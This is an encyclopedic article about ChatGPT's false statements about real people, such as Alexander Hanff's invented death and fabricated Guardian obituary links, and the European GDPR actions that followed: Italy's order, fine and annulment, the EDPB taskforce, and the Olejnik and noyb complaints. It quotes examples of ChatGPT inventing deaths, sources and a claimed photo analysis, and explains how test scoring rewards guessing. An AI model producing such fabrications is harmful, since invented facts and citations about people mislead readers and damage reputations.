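# Alexander Hanff and the European Actions over ChatGPT's False Statements about People

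## What ChatGPT said about Alexander Hanff, and what the law requires

ChatGPT is a chatbot that the American company OpenAI released at the end of 2022. It runs on a large language model, a program that has learned statistical patterns from large amounts of text and uses them to write new text piece by piece. Its answers are fluent whether or not they are true, and researchers call the false ones hallucinations. Some hallucinations are about real people. In Europe, those people can turn to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU law on the use of information about identifiable people, which also applies in Norway. Several have done so since 2023, and national regulators have opened their own cases, beginning with Italy's order against ChatGPT in spring 2023.

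An early example is Alexander Hanff, a privacy consultant and campaigner. *Alexander Hanff, CIPP/E, CIPT, FIP*, a profile by the professional association IAPP, lists three years at the British campaign group Privacy International, direct involvement in developing the GDPR, and a consultancy in Sweden.

### The exchange

Hanff had avoided ChatGPT until early 2023, when a colleague posted an answer in which it had made things up about the colleague. Hanff then tried the same test on himself and published the result in *ChatGPT should be considered a malevolent AI and destroyed* (2023), an opinion article for the British technology news site The Register.

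Hanff's first prompt was "Please tell me who is Alexander Hanff." The first three paragraphs of ChatGPT's answer summarised his career as a privacy technologist. The summary was flattering and mostly correct, but it gave the wrong birthplace (London) and birth year (1971). In the fourth paragraph, ChatGPT said he had died in 2019.

Hanff asked how he had died, and ChatGPT replied that public reports gave no cause. When he asked how it knew of the death, and then what the media had reported, it cited coverage in several news outlets, including The Guardian. Finally, he asked for a link to the Guardian obituary, expecting that ChatGPT would be unable to support the story. It produced web addresses for articles that had never existed.

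He then spent days searching the web for any page that stated or hinted that he had died, and found none. Several people who had read about the exchange on social media asked ChatGPT the same question. By Hanff's account, they got much the same answer, including the obituaries, so a one-off random error is an unlikely explanation.

ChatGPT also described other living people as dead. In *WTF?! ChatGPT says that I'm dead*, Tony Polanco wrote that a friend looked him up in February 2023 and got a largely correct profile of a games journalist who "passed away on April 2021". A follow-up question moved the death to September 13, 2021, at the age of 38, though Polanco was 41. As in Hanff's case, ChatGPT said the cause was undisclosed and referred to reports of the death. Steve Dunlop (2023), in *Does ChatGPT Think You're Dead?*, asked for a short essay on his career as a television reporter. The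 essay praised his coverage of the "Son of Sam" murders, which he never covered, and ended with his death in 1999. In the comments under Bernoff's *Why ChatGPT lies about me*, a public relations executive named Gerard Corbett quoted an answer that said he had died in January 2021. He corrected it and got an apology, but when he entered his name again, ChatGPT gave his dates as 1947–2014.

These cases come from people who noticed the error and wrote about it. Nobody counted the biographies that didn't report a death, so the cases can't show how often ChatGPT makes this mistake. But the two different years it gave for Corbett's death suggest that it wasn't looking the date up in a stored record, which would have returned the same year each time.

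### Where a false death comes from

A language model assigns a probability to each possible continuation of a text and builds its answer from likely ones. A writer for the British magazine Prospect asked a group of friends, some of them notable academics, to request their own biographies from ChatGPT, and several received glowing accounts that ended in an untimely death. The writer attributes this to the many obituaries among the biographies a model is trained on. Pages about living people also seldom state that the person is alive. After three admiring paragraphs about someone's career, a paragraph about their death is therefore a plausible continuation. The wording of the other false profiles is consistent with this explanation. Polanco's, for example, included the line "His passing was a great loss to the gaming industry", which is typical of an obituary. This is also the likely explanation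 for ChatGPT's answer about Hanff, but it is unconfirmed because nobody has traced the computation behind that answer.

The wrong birth year has a slightly different cause, for which there is a mathematical treatment. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a paper from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, start from the first stage of training, in which a model learns the distribution of text in a large corpus. They compare producing a true statement with the easier job of judging whether a given statement is valid. Any language model can do the second job: count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. They then prove that

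$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\cdot \text{err}_{\text{iiv}} \;-\; \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} \;-\; \delta$$

In this formula, err is the share of the model's output that is false, and err with the subscript "iiv" (for "Is-It-Valid") is the share of statements the model misjudges on a test made up half of true statements and half of random errors. The fraction is the number of valid statements divided by the number of plausible false ones. It is tiny for birthdays, where one date is right and 364 are wrong. The last term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities differ from those in the training text, and ordinary training pushes it towards zero. If a fact is impossible to learn, the model can do little better than guess, so its error on the test is close to one half and its output on that fact is almost always wrong.

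Models have trouble with birthdays that are rare in the training text. A name doesn't reveal a birthday, so a model must learn the date from that text, preferably from many repetitions. Kalai and colleagues show that the error rate on such arbitrary facts should be at least roughly the share of them that occur exactly once in the training data. If a fifth of birthdays occur once, a model that has only been through pretraining should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. The researchers asked a leading open model for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

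Later training ought to teach a model to answer "I don't know", but most tests discourage this by giving one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess with a one in ten chance of being right therefore earns a tenth of a point on average, more than abstaining would. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed, nine gave no credit for abstaining. They propose telling the model the penalty for a wrong answer in advance. If it should answer only when more than 90% confident, a wrong answer would lose nine points. They also reject the common view that hallucination is inevitable, since a system that looked up answers in a database and otherwise replied "I don't know" would not hallucinate. That point matters here because the legal question is what a company could reasonably have done.

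Once the false death was in the conversation, it became part of the text that the model had to continue. The usual answer to a question about the cause of death takes the death for granted, and the usual answer to one about media coverage names newspapers that run obituaries. Newspaper web addresses follow a regular pattern of section, date and headline words, so a model can produce a convincing one for an article that does not exist. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), an earlier theoretical paper, gives references to non-existent articles as a typical case of hallucination.

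The Guardian found that ChatGPT had invented articles and bylines in the newspaper's name, Futurism reported. A writer at the Philippine news site Rappler asked ChatGPT for a link to an opinion piece it had attributed to her, but the link led to nothing. The most damaging case was covered by the ABA Journal: ChatGPT named the American law professor Jonathan Turley as a sexual harasser and cited a Washington Post article that does not exist.

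### Hanff's argument

Hanff's main worry was what would happen when other software relied on such answers. He imagines a recruitment agency that receives 11,000 applications for one job and uses an AI system to remove candidates who are not real people. The system flags one applicant as dead, citing obituaries, and discards the application. The applicant assumes that someone else was better. In his second scenario, a bank uses a similar system for the identity and money-laundering checks on a mortgage. Because criminals use dead people's identities, the applicant might lose the loan and face a criminal investigation.

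Hanff offers no actual case of either. His evidence is that he founded a start-up in 2018 and had spoken to recruitment, insurance and credit-reference businesses that wanted to use AI in these ways. This shows demand for such systems, but it doesn't support his guarantee that the scenarios were already real or soon would be. He is still right on the main point, that a person cannot contest an error they never hear about, and that a fabricated citation makes the error harder for anyone else to catch.

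Hanff also argued that ChatGPT should never have held any information about him. He had sent OpenAI a formal letter asking what data about him the system could access and why it had described him as dead, and had asked similar questions on social media. OpenAI had not replied by the time he wrote about it. He concluded that ChatGPT was malevolent, or that people could make it so, and that it should be destroyed.

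ChatGPT could be "malevolent" only if it had a motive, and the article is weakest on this point. Hanff writes of ChatGPT doubling down on a lie and asks what else it might do to avoid being exposed as a liar. Yet he introduces it as a "non-intelligent, response-predicting" model, and prediction explains every step of the exchange, including the fake link. He put the matter much better in a later post about Google's Gemini chatbot, That Privacy Guy's *I asked Google's AI who threatens the world* (2026). There he agrees that a language model "has no genuine idea why it produces what it produces", though he still writes of the machine's decisions. In the same post he turns from motive to the company's liability for its output, which is a stronger argument.

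A second step in Hanff's argument relies on a list of seven ethical frameworks, including privacy by design and "non-maleficence" (doing no harm), under which OpenAI had supposedly trained ChatGPT. He took the list from Jon Neiditz, a lawyer interested in AI ethics, and cites no OpenAI document for it. He argues that either OpenAI did not use the frameworks or they do not work. But the frameworks are principles for the people who design a system. A developer could sincerely hold all seven and still release a model that gets rare facts wrong, because none of them changes the statistics of the training data or how the tests are scored.

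Hanff also reports that ChatGPT stopped declaring him dead because several people had told it he was alive. Corbett's experience suggests otherwise. ChatGPT apologized to him, but when he asked again, it said he was dead and gave a different year. Corbett is only one person in a comment thread, so this is weak evidence, but it is consistent with how the software works. A correction typed into a conversation becomes part of the text that the model is continuing, so the rest of that conversation tends to respect it, but it does not change the model that answers the next person. OpenAI could have used the conversations about Hanff to train a later version, or changed the system for other reasons, or later questioners may have happened to get a better answer. For anyone in Hanff's position, correcting the chatbot is no substitute for a claim against the company.

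### The GDPR, applied to his case

The GDPR puts its duties on the controller, the company or body that decides why and how to use personal data. For ChatGPT, that is OpenAI. The law also applies to companies outside the EU if they offer services to people in it. Personal data means any information relating to an identifiable living person. The information does not have to be true, since the GDPR gives people a right to correct false data. Hanff is alive, so ChatGPT's false statement that he died in 2019 is his personal data.

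**Accuracy.** Under Article 5(1)(d), personal data must be accurate, and the controller must take "every reasonable step" to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay. ChatGPT's first answer to Hanff got at least three facts wrong: his birthplace, his birth year and whether he was alive. The Vienna-based privacy organisation noyb, which files GDPR complaints on behalf of individuals, reads the rule strictly. Its *AI hallucinations* says companies must make sure that the personal data they produce about people are accurate. Article 5(1)(d) itself is slightly less strict, because it measures accuracy against the purpose of the processing. OpenAI might reply that ChatGPT's purpose is to generate text and that users know it makes mistakes. It used a similar argument in its public statement on the Turley case, in the ABA Journal, saying that it tries to be open with users that answers may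 be inaccurate. That defence is awkward in Hanff's case because ChatGPT supplied newspaper sources for its answer.

**Access.** Article 15 lets people ask a controller whether it holds data about them, see that data, and get any available information about its source. The controller has one month to respond, which it can extend by two more for complex requests. A request needs no special form, so Hanff's letter may well have counted as one, at least where it asked what data the system had. His question about why ChatGPT had described him as dead asks for more than Article 15 requires. The silence he complained of was not yet a breach, because he first used ChatGPT the week before he wrote his article and the month could not have run out.

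The right of access also helps somewhat in Hanff's two scenarios. The recruitment agency and the bank would themselves be controllers, so a rejected applicant could ask them what data they held. Article 22 also restricts decisions with serious effects that a machine makes alone. But as Hanff pointed out, the applicant would first have to suspect something.

**Rectification and erasure.** Article 16 entitles a person to the correction of inaccurate data, which Fortune (2024) summarised as the power to force companies to correct what they hold. A company can correct an ordinary database by changing the entry, but ChatGPT may have no entry to change, only a tendency to produce a certain sentence. Techdirt's *Can ChatGPT Violate Your Privacy Rights If It Doesn't Store Your Data?* reports OpenAI's admission that it cannot correct false information in ChatGPT, but doubts that a law about stored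 data fits such a system. Hanff could have demanded that OpenAI stop ChatGPT from declaring him dead, but the main dispute would have been over how OpenAI was to do so.

Article 17, on erasure, comes closest to his claim that the data should not have been there at all. It applies, among other cases, where the controller processed the data unlawfully. Under the GDPR, a company needs one of six legal grounds to use information about someone. Consent is one, but a company can also rely on a "legitimate interest" that outweighs the person's own interests. As the controller, OpenAI would have had to prove that it had such a ground. If it could not, Hanff would have been entitled to have his own data removed, but not to have ChatGPT destroyed, although a regulator can ban a use of personal data altogether.

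Anyone who believes that a controller has broken these rules can complain under Article 77 to a data protection authority, the national regulator that enforces the GDPR. They can do so in the country where they live or work, or where the infringement took place. The authority must investigate and report back. A letter to the company does not trigger this process. *Complaint Against Unlawful Processing of Personal Data* (Gawronski, 2023), filed with the Polish authority on behalf of Lukasz Olejnik, names the OpenAI company in San Francisco and the articles it allegedly broke. The list of Hanff's blog posts that accompanies That Privacy Guy's *GTA 6, player profiling and the law* includes a 2026 complaint to Malta's regulator about the AI company Anthropic and two complaints concerning Shopify, but none against OpenAI.

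Which authority would have decided Hanff's case depends on the date. Under the EU's one-stop shop, the authority in the country where a company has its main EU establishment leads cross-border cases against it. A complainant can still file with their home authority, which passes the case on. The other authorities concerned can object to the lead authority's draft decision, and if they cannot agree, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), on which they all sit, settles the dispute. In early 2023 OpenAI had no establishment in the EU, so any national authority could act against it directly. For example, the Swedish regulator would have kept a complaint from Hanff in Sweden. OpenAI has had its European base in Dublin since February 2024, so the same complaint about ChatGPT's present answers would go to Ireland's Data Protection Commission.

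## Italy's order against ChatGPT and the joint European taskforce

The Italian case began with a data leak. On 20 March 2023, a few weeks after Hanff's article appeared, some ChatGPT users saw the titles of strangers' conversations instead of their own. In its final decision on the case, *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, attributed the leak to a bug in an open-source software library. The bug may also have exposed names, email addresses, and the last four digits and expiry dates of payment cards. The problem lasted nine hours and affected 1.2% of the paying subscribers active at the time, including up to 440 in Italy.

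OpenAI fixed the bug the same day. It reported the leak to the Irish authority and assumed that it would tell the other authorities. But OpenAI had no Irish company yet, and the Garante opened its investigation based on press reports.

That investigation soon went beyond the leak. On 30 March the Garante's president issued an urgent order that temporarily barred OpenAI from processing the personal data of people in Italy. OpenAI had not told users, or anyone else whose data it had collected, what it was doing with the data. The Garante could see no legal ground for using personal data to train the model. It also objected that ChatGPT's statements about people did not always match the facts, which made the personal data inaccurate. OpenAI also did not check users' ages, although it set a minimum of 13. The Garante would probably have issued the order even without the objection about accuracy.

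AGI's *"Raccolta illecita di dati", dal Garante stop a ChatGPT* (2023) reported that the order took effect at once. The order restricted the use of data and did not mention switching the service off, but OpenAI could hardly run ChatGPT in Italy without processing Italians' data. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, OpenAI blocked access from Italy and offered to cooperate.

### The April conditions

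After a video meeting with OpenAI's managers on 5 April, the Garante agreed to suspend the order if the company met certain conditions. The Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) lists nine, seven of which OpenAI had to meet by 30 April. Some concerned only users, such as an age check and a way to keep their conversations out of training. Others gave rights to people who had never opened ChatGPT:

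- OpenAI had to publish a notice explaining how it collected and used people's data for training, and what rights they had.
- It had to provide an online tool for objecting to the use of data that it had obtained from third parties.
- It had to provide a tool for correcting false personal data in ChatGPT's answers. If correction was technically impossible, the person could have their data erased instead.
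- It had to run a campaign in the Italian media, with content agreed with the Garante, to tell people that it had probably collected their data.

The condition on correction matters most for someone in Hanff's position. If OpenAI claimed that it could not correct inaccurate data about a person, it had to erase the data.

OpenAI replied on 28 April that it had met the seven conditions. It had put up a form where Europeans could object or ask for erasure. On correction, it said only that it was continuing its research and that people could send requests by email or through the same form. The Garante let ChatGPT return to Italy that day, according to the timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine*.

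OpenAI's later replies show what it meant by these words. In November 2023 it told the Garante that it corrected errors where it could, for example by fine-tuning, which means training the model further on selected examples, and that where this failed, it kept the person's information out of ChatGPT's answers. At a hearing in April 2024 it said that erasure meant ChatGPT would stop returning the data and OpenAI would filter them out of the training of future models. Neither step removes anything from the model already in use. OpenAI argued that there was nothing to remove, because the model consists of strings of numbers that link each word to the likely next one and is not a database.

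So a failed correction and a successful erasure have much the same result, a filter on ChatGPT's answers. A filter would have stopped ChatGPT from saying that Hanff was dead, but it would also have blocked the three mostly correct paragraphs about his career and any statement that he was alive.

OpenAI also said at the hearing that it had received no complaints or requests from people exercising their rights between November 2022 and March 2023, and argued that users had therefore presumably suffered no harm. Hanff says he sent his letter within that period, though OpenAI may have been referring only to Italy. The argument is weak in any case, because most people did not know that OpenAI had their data. The Garante found that this lack of information had made it impossible in practice for them to exercise their rights.

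### Was the ban an overreaction?

Three days after the order, Antonio (2023) criticised its haste in a post to the mailing list of the Nexa research centre in Turin, pointing out that it contained no explanation of why the matter was so urgent. He suspected that the real reason was the leak, not the personal data that ChatGPT might produce in answer to a prompt.

The Garante's later findings give this criticism some support. OpenAI had fixed the bug ten days before the order, and the Garante eventually rated the failure to report the leak as a low-severity breach. The other problems dated from ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, so they were no more urgent on 30 March than they had been in February. Some of the repairs were also already under way. On 11 January, OpenAI had begun to document its legal basis for training, and it had a draft by 24 February.

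The leak was the smallest part of the case. ChatGPT had 1.8 million monthly users in Italy in March 2023, and OpenAI's training data potentially covered every Italian with public information online. None of them had received a notice. OpenAI confirmed at the hearing that people who did not use ChatGPT had no way to opt out until the Garante intervened. According to the Garante, the company committed to age checks only after the April decision.

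This is a good argument that the Garante should have acted, but a weaker one that it had to stop the service. The April decision, which listed measures and deadlines, was milder, and the Garante could have tried that approach first. But OpenAI offered a meeting on 3 April, four days after the order, and was back in Italy with new tools within the month. It's hard to believe a letter would have worked as fast. The order left Italian users without ChatGPT for about four weeks.

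### The €15 million fine

The investigation continued after ChatGPT's return. On 26 January 2024 the Garante sent OpenAI a notice of alleged breaches, including one of the accuracy principle.

In its defence on accuracy, OpenAI said that it had used a pop-up since the launch to warn users that answers could be wrong, and that it repeated the warning in its terms and help pages. It said that no one can make a language model 100% accurate, and that it was working on accuracy because better answers are more useful, not because anyone should rely on ChatGPT for facts. It also cited a November 2023 study in which its models had the lowest hallucination rate among the main services.

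Even if the average error rate is low, ChatGPT is more likely to be wrong about people who are rarely mentioned on the web, because models tend to get rare facts wrong. OpenAI told the hearing that its model learned only from information that appeared several times on the web, which was meant to exclude data about ordinary people. That may protect their privacy, but it doesn't make ChatGPT's answers more accurate if it still responds to questions about them.

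The Garante adopted its decision on 2 November 2024 and published it on 20 December. The fine came to €15 million, about 1.58% of OpenAI's worldwide turnover in 2023. It did not rest on accuracy at all, as the breakdown in the decision makes clear:

| Charge in the January 2024 notice | Decision of November 2024 |
|---|---|
| Failure to report the March 2023 leak to the Garante | €320,000 |
| No proof of a legal ground chosen before launch; poor privacy information; no age checks | €9 million for all three |
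| Failure to run the information campaign as ordered | €5.68 million |
| Breach of the rule on children's consent | No breach found |
| Inaccurate output | No fine; file sent to Ireland |

More than a third of the total fine was for the information campaign, because OpenAI had placed an interview and notices in newspapers without first agreeing the content with the Garante. The decision also required OpenAI to run a new six-month campaign.

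The Garante left the question of accuracy to the Irish Data Protection Commission because of the one-stop shop, which applied to OpenAI from 15 February 2024. It reasoned that it could still punish breaches that had ended before that date, but that continuing breaches, including ChatGPT's false output, now belonged to the Irish regulator. The Garante called the legal question "far from resolved" and OpenAI's countermeasures a work in progress, and it made no finding either way on accuracy. It also left to Ireland the question of whether a "legitimate interest" can justify training on people's data. On the legal ground, it found only that OpenAI could not prove it had chosen one before it launched ChatGPT.

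### The annulment

OpenAI challenged the decision in court in Rome. In March 2025 a judge suspended payment of the fine on condition that the company provide a bank guarantee for the full sum. On 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the decision because the Garante had not been competent to make it.

The dispute centred on a 2019 EDPB opinion about companies that set up in the EU while a case against them is pending. Under the opinion, the case then passes to the authority of the country where the company has set up. The EDPB described the opinion's subject as "mainly" continuing breaches, and the Garante took this to mean that cases over completed breaches stayed with the authority already handling them.

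The court disagreed. It held that "mainly" does not mean "only", and that the EDPB had used the word because a company is more likely to move during a long breach than a short one. In the court's view, competence depends on whether the authority has taken its final decision before the company sets up in the EU. The court also objected that if competence depended on whether a breach had ended, a judge would have to examine the breach before knowing whether the authority could rule on it, and one case could be split between two countries. OpenAI's case had just been split in this way, while other authorities with open investigations of the company had sent their files to Dublin.

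The court accepted that the Garante had lawfully opened the sanction proceedings in January 2024, but the Garante lost competence less than three weeks later and issued its fine more than eight months after that. The ruling does not affect the 2023 order or the April conditions, because OpenAI challenged only the 2024 decision.

The court's full reasons, which became available on 28 May, show that it never examined whether OpenAI had complied with the GDPR. The legal scholars Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga pointed this out, according to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed*. The day after the judgment, Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) had incorrectly described it as overturning the substance of the Garante's decision. Digital Policy Alert's timeline ends with the annulment and lists no appeal.

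### The taskforce

OpenAI had no lead authority in early 2023, and several other national regulators opened their own investigations of ChatGPT after the Italian order, as CPO Magazine reported. They could easily have reached different conclusions about the same software, so on 13 April 2023 the EDPB set up a taskforce to help them exchange information and work towards a common reading of the law. Every EU authority took part, according to *AI, ChatGPT And The EDPB* (2024) by the Irish law firm William Fry.

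Only the national authorities, not the taskforce, could fine OpenAI or order it to change anything. The taskforce's report, adopted on 23 May 2024, did not bind those authorities. PONT Data&Privacy's *EDPB report on the work of the ChatGPT Taskforce* (2024) describes the report's contents as preliminary views that do not prejudge any national investigation.

According to the Garante's summary of the report, the taskforce accepted that OpenAI processes data to train a model, not necessarily to supply accurate facts. The system works with probabilities, so it can give biased results, but users will probably take its answers as factually accurate even when they are not. OpenAI should therefore explain how ChatGPT produces its answers and how limited their reliability is. Even a good explanation does not release the company from the accuracy principle. Reuters' *EU data protection board says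 ChatGPT still not meeting data accuracy standards* (2024) quotes the report on such measures: "they are not sufficient to comply with the data accuracy principle".

This partly answers the argument that ChatGPT's purpose is only to generate text. The taskforce accepted that description of its purpose but did not accept that a disclaimer was enough. That is sensible, because people who ask ChatGPT who someone is want facts, and it answers in the style of an encyclopedia. But the Garante's summary contains no standard for deciding when output is accurate enough, and no requirements for OpenAI beyond warning people.

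The taskforce said that warnings alone were insufficient, but it was up to a national authority to decide whether OpenAI's other measures, such as fine-tuning and filters, met the legal test. The Reuters headline also makes the report sound like a final ruling.

### Does the model itself contain personal data?

OpenAI's remark about strings of numbers relates to a dispute among regulators. In a July 2024 discussion paper, the data protection authority of the German state of Hamburg argued that a large language model contains no personal data. Training breaks text into tokens, which are often fragments of words, and the model stores statistical relations between them instead of records about people. On this view, the rights of access, correction and erasure apply to a chatbot's inputs and outputs, but not to the model.

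The EDPB took a different position in Opinion 28/2024, adopted on 17 December 2024. It held that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, and that authorities must assess each model separately. A model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract the personal data used to train it, or obtain that data through queries, even by accident.

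The EDPB's newer *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), adopted for public consultation on 7 July 2026, also warn that a model may memorise and reproduce training data. They acknowledge that developers cannot easily delete personal data from a trained model with present technology, which makes sense only if some models contain such data. Memorisation is the strongest evidence against Hamburg's position as a general rule, because a model that can recite someone's address holds that address in some usable form.

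Hanff found no page that said he had died, so ChatGPT probably invented his death rather than repeating something it had memorised. A test based on extracting training data therefore does not fit his case well. The answer he received was still his personal data under either view, but the dispute affects the remedy. If Hamburg is right, he could demand a change in ChatGPT's answers, and a filter might be enough. If the EDPB is right and the model holds data about him, he could also make demands about the model itself, though the EDPB admits these would be hard to carry out.

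Opinion 28/2024 also bears on Hanff's complaint that ChatGPT should never have had his data. The EDPB repeats in the guidelines that developing a conversational agent can be a legitimate interest, but the developer must still show that it needs the personal data. The greater the effect on the people concerned, the harder it is to rely on legitimate interest, so a chatbot's false statements could also count against the company.

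The guidelines are firmer on false output than the taskforce was. Developers should consider the end result of training and reduce the risk of incorrect answers. If a developer expects a model on the market to produce personal data, the model should comply with the accuracy principle. This moves the test from the purpose of training to the answers people will receive, which makes it harder for OpenAI to argue that its purpose was only to generate text. But the guidelines are still a consultation draft, and the EDPB may change them.

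The EDPB recommends that developers collect data from reliable sources, record the date of collection and check samples for errors before training. These steps would help when a model repeats an outdated or mistaken web page, but they would not prevent false claims like ChatGPT's that Hanff had died, because a model can invent such claims even when its training data contains no errors.

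## Three complaints by individuals, 2023 to 2025

On 27 March 2023, three days before the Garante's order, Lukasz Olejnik, an independent cybersecurity and privacy researcher, emailed OpenAI about a biography that ChatGPT had written of him. After months of correspondence failed to resolve the matter, he complained to the Polish data protection authority in August. noyb then filed complaints for two other people who had also contacted OpenAI first, in Austria in April 2024 and in Norway in March 2025.

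### Lukasz Olejnik's biography

ChatGPT's errors about Olejnik were less dramatic than a false report of a death. It gave the wrong title and date for a paper on web browsing histories and credited him with several articles he had not written. In *AI, LLMs, GDPR complaint, and human dignity*, Olejnik objects to calling this a hallucination and worries that users will trust what they read.

He also asked ChatGPT whether he was male or female. It answered male, and when he asked how it knew, it described an analysis of photographs and of biographical details from several sources. His lawyer, Maciej Gawronski, cited this description in the complaint as a sign of how OpenAI processes data, but it is poor evidence. ChatGPT handled only text at the time, so it probably invented the photographs, as it had the articles.

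In his email, Olejnik asked OpenAI for all the information it had about him, including data from outside sources, and for the logic of any automatic processing. He also asked it to correct the biography. The email contradicts OpenAI's later statement to the Garante that it had received no such requests by the end of that month, unless the company was referring only to Italy.

According to Gawronski, OpenAI first treated the matter as settled because it had blocked ChatGPT from answering questions containing Olejnik's name. On 18 April, OpenAI wrote that it could not change the statement Olejnik had flagged, but could stop ChatGPT from producing his name, and asked whether he wanted that. Gawronski doesn't explain why OpenAI offered a block it had supposedly already imposed. Olejnik had not asked for a block, and calls it "an obvious misunderstanding".

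OpenAI answered Olejnik's access request with a PDF covering the kinds of data it holds about any customer, such as account details, payments, chats and uploads. The PDF left out the training data, although OpenAI admits that these include personal data. OpenAI described where it got its data in one sentence, which mentioned public sources, "such as the Internet", and third parties. When Olejnik asked who had received his data, OpenAI sent a list of its subcontractors.

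Gawronski's argument here is well supported. In January 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a controller must name the actual recipients of someone's data if it can identify them, and OpenAI presumably knows its own suppliers and affiliates. He adds that everyone who asks ChatGPT about Olejnik is also a recipient, though for them a general category would be enough.

In an email of 6 May, OpenAI stated that it made automated decisions, apparently because someone had left out the word "not", and it later corrected this. It argued that Article 22 did not apply because a human user always writes the prompt. But software can also send prompts by itself, as in Hanff's recruitment scenario, although there the agency, not OpenAI, would reject the applicant. The last reply, on 7 June, contained more general information about how the models work.

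The complaint of 29 August alleges four kinds of breach:

- unlawful, unfair and opaque processing (Article 5(1)(a));
- an inadequate answer to the access request (Articles 12 and 15);
- failure to correct inaccurate data (Articles 12 and 16);
- failure to build data protection into ChatGPT's design (Article 25(1)).

Gawronski also argues that OpenAI breached the accuracy principle, but leaves this claim out of his final list. According to the Personal Data Protection Office's *The technology has to be compliant with the GDPR* (2023), Olejnik also objected that OpenAI had acquired his data in 2021 and should have told him when it used the data for training.

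He asked the Polish authority to open proceedings and to make OpenAI give him access to his personal data and correct it. He also wanted OpenAI to hand over its data protection impact assessment, which examines the risks its data processing poses to people. He did not ask for a fine. Gawronski (2023), in *Letter to supplement the position of Mr. Łukasz Olejnik in the complaint*, wrote that his client cared more about how OpenAI would treat personal data in future than about establishing past violations.

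On correction, Gawronski concedes that the accuracy principle is not absolute and that a controller need not look for errors, but says it must react when someone reports one. He argues that since OpenAI can already block certain output, it could also build a module that checks ChatGPT's answers against a database of corrected results. In the later letter, he pointed to a feature of Google's Bard chatbot that checked its answers against web results. He asked whether OpenAI had studied anything similar, or "machine unlearning", the removal of particular data's influence from a trained model.

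Correcting false claims is harder than he makes it sound. A block only has to match a name, while a correcting module would have to detect a false claim in any wording or language and supply the correct information. It would also have to catch new false claims, since a model that makes up one article can make up a different one later. But it is fair to ask whether OpenAI had ever looked for a solution, because the law requires every reasonable step, and a company that hasn't looked can hardly show that no such step exists.

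### The invented birth date

noyb's Austrian complaint of 29 April 2024 concerns a single fact. ChatGPT repeatedly gave the wrong date of birth for a man whom noyb described only as a public figure. Meyer (2024), in *Meta archnemesis turns his attention to OpenAI’s ‘hallucinations’*, identifies him as Max Schrems, noyb's founder, who confirmed it.

Schrems asked OpenAI to correct or erase the birth date and to show him the data it held about him. According to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024), OpenAI replied that correction was impossible. It could filter ChatGPT's answers to certain prompts, such as those containing his name, but the filter would block everything about him, not only his birth date.

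That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement to the Garante five months earlier that it could correct some errors by fine-tuning. OpenAI may have tried and failed to correct Schrems's birthday this way, or it may have thought one date was not worth the effort. Which excuse applies matters under a rule about reasonable steps.

ChatGPT could also have declined to answer, which would have made both a correction and a block unnecessary. noyb complains that it kept supplying wrong dates instead of telling users that it lacked the data. Kalai and colleagues found a similar problem with birthdays, which they linked to tests that reward guessing.

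As for access, noyb says OpenAI disclosed nothing about the data it processed, their sources or their recipients. OpenAI sent Schrems another reply in June 2024, but noyb's case log, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2024), describes it as apparently incomplete too.

OpenAI explained its difficulty more fully in a separate case that began with a complaint in the Netherlands. The Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025) sets out OpenAI's answer to a person who wanted a copy of all their data in the training set. OpenAI said the training data are unstructured and it has no index for finding a given individual. It can search for a specific identifier, such as an email address, but this would miss other passages about the same person. It searched for this person's email address and found nothing.

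For someone in Schrems's position, a search like that is nearly useless, because articles about people seldom include their email addresses. A search for the full name would find more, but also text about anyone who shares it. Maartje de Graaf, a lawyer at noyb, asks for less. She says a company can keep records of the training data it used and so at least have an idea of its sources. That requires only a list of datasets rather than an index of people, and OpenAI's explanation does not show why it couldn't provide such a list.

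noyb relies on the accuracy principle and the rights to rectification and access. It asked the Austrian authority to investigate how OpenAI ensures that its models' personal data are accurate, to order a proper answer to the access request, and to bring the processing into line with the GDPR. Unlike Olejnik, it also asked for a fine.

Techdirt argues that noyb went too far with this complaint. A wrong birthday does little harm, which could count against Schrems when an authority decides how much effort was reasonable. But the case is a very clear test of the law, because nobody can dispute the right answer, and if OpenAI cannot correct a date, it is unlikely to manage anything more complicated.

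### Blocking and correcting

Olejnik and Schrems both wanted ChatGPT to get a fact about them right, but OpenAI offered instead to stop it from saying anything about them. A private individual may be glad of that, while a consultant such as Olejnik or Hanff would also lose the accurate parts of what ChatGPT says about them.

A crude version of such a block became public in late 2024. *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (Willison, 2024) describes how ChatGPT stopped with an error when it was about to produce any of several names. The names included Jonathan Turley, the law professor it had accused of harassment, and Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who settled with OpenAI after ChatGPT made false claims about him. A filter of this kind affects everyone who shares a blocked name.

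The block applied only to the consumer versions of ChatGPT, not to the company's API, which other companies use to connect their software to OpenAI's models. Software like that in Hanff's recruitment and mortgage scenarios would use the API, so the block did not cover the cases he worried about most.

noyb's legal objection is that blocking only hides the false data while OpenAI goes on processing them, and that the GDPR covers internal data as much as data a company shares. That is right about a customer file. Whether it is right about a language model depends on whether there is any false data inside to process, which is the question that divides Hamburg's regulator from the EDPB. Heise's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer* makes the point that a chatbot can give out false information that is not stored anywhere.

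OpenAI's position has changed little. In its 2023 privacy policy, which Gawronski quotes, OpenAI said that it might be unable to correct an error and that people could ask for removal instead. According to its current help page, *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT*, people can ask OpenAI to keep inaccurate information about them out of ChatGPT's answers, which the company classes as erasure or objection. Its policy for users outside Europe still makes correction depend on "the technical capabilities of our models", according to ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Considers Correction Requests by Law*.

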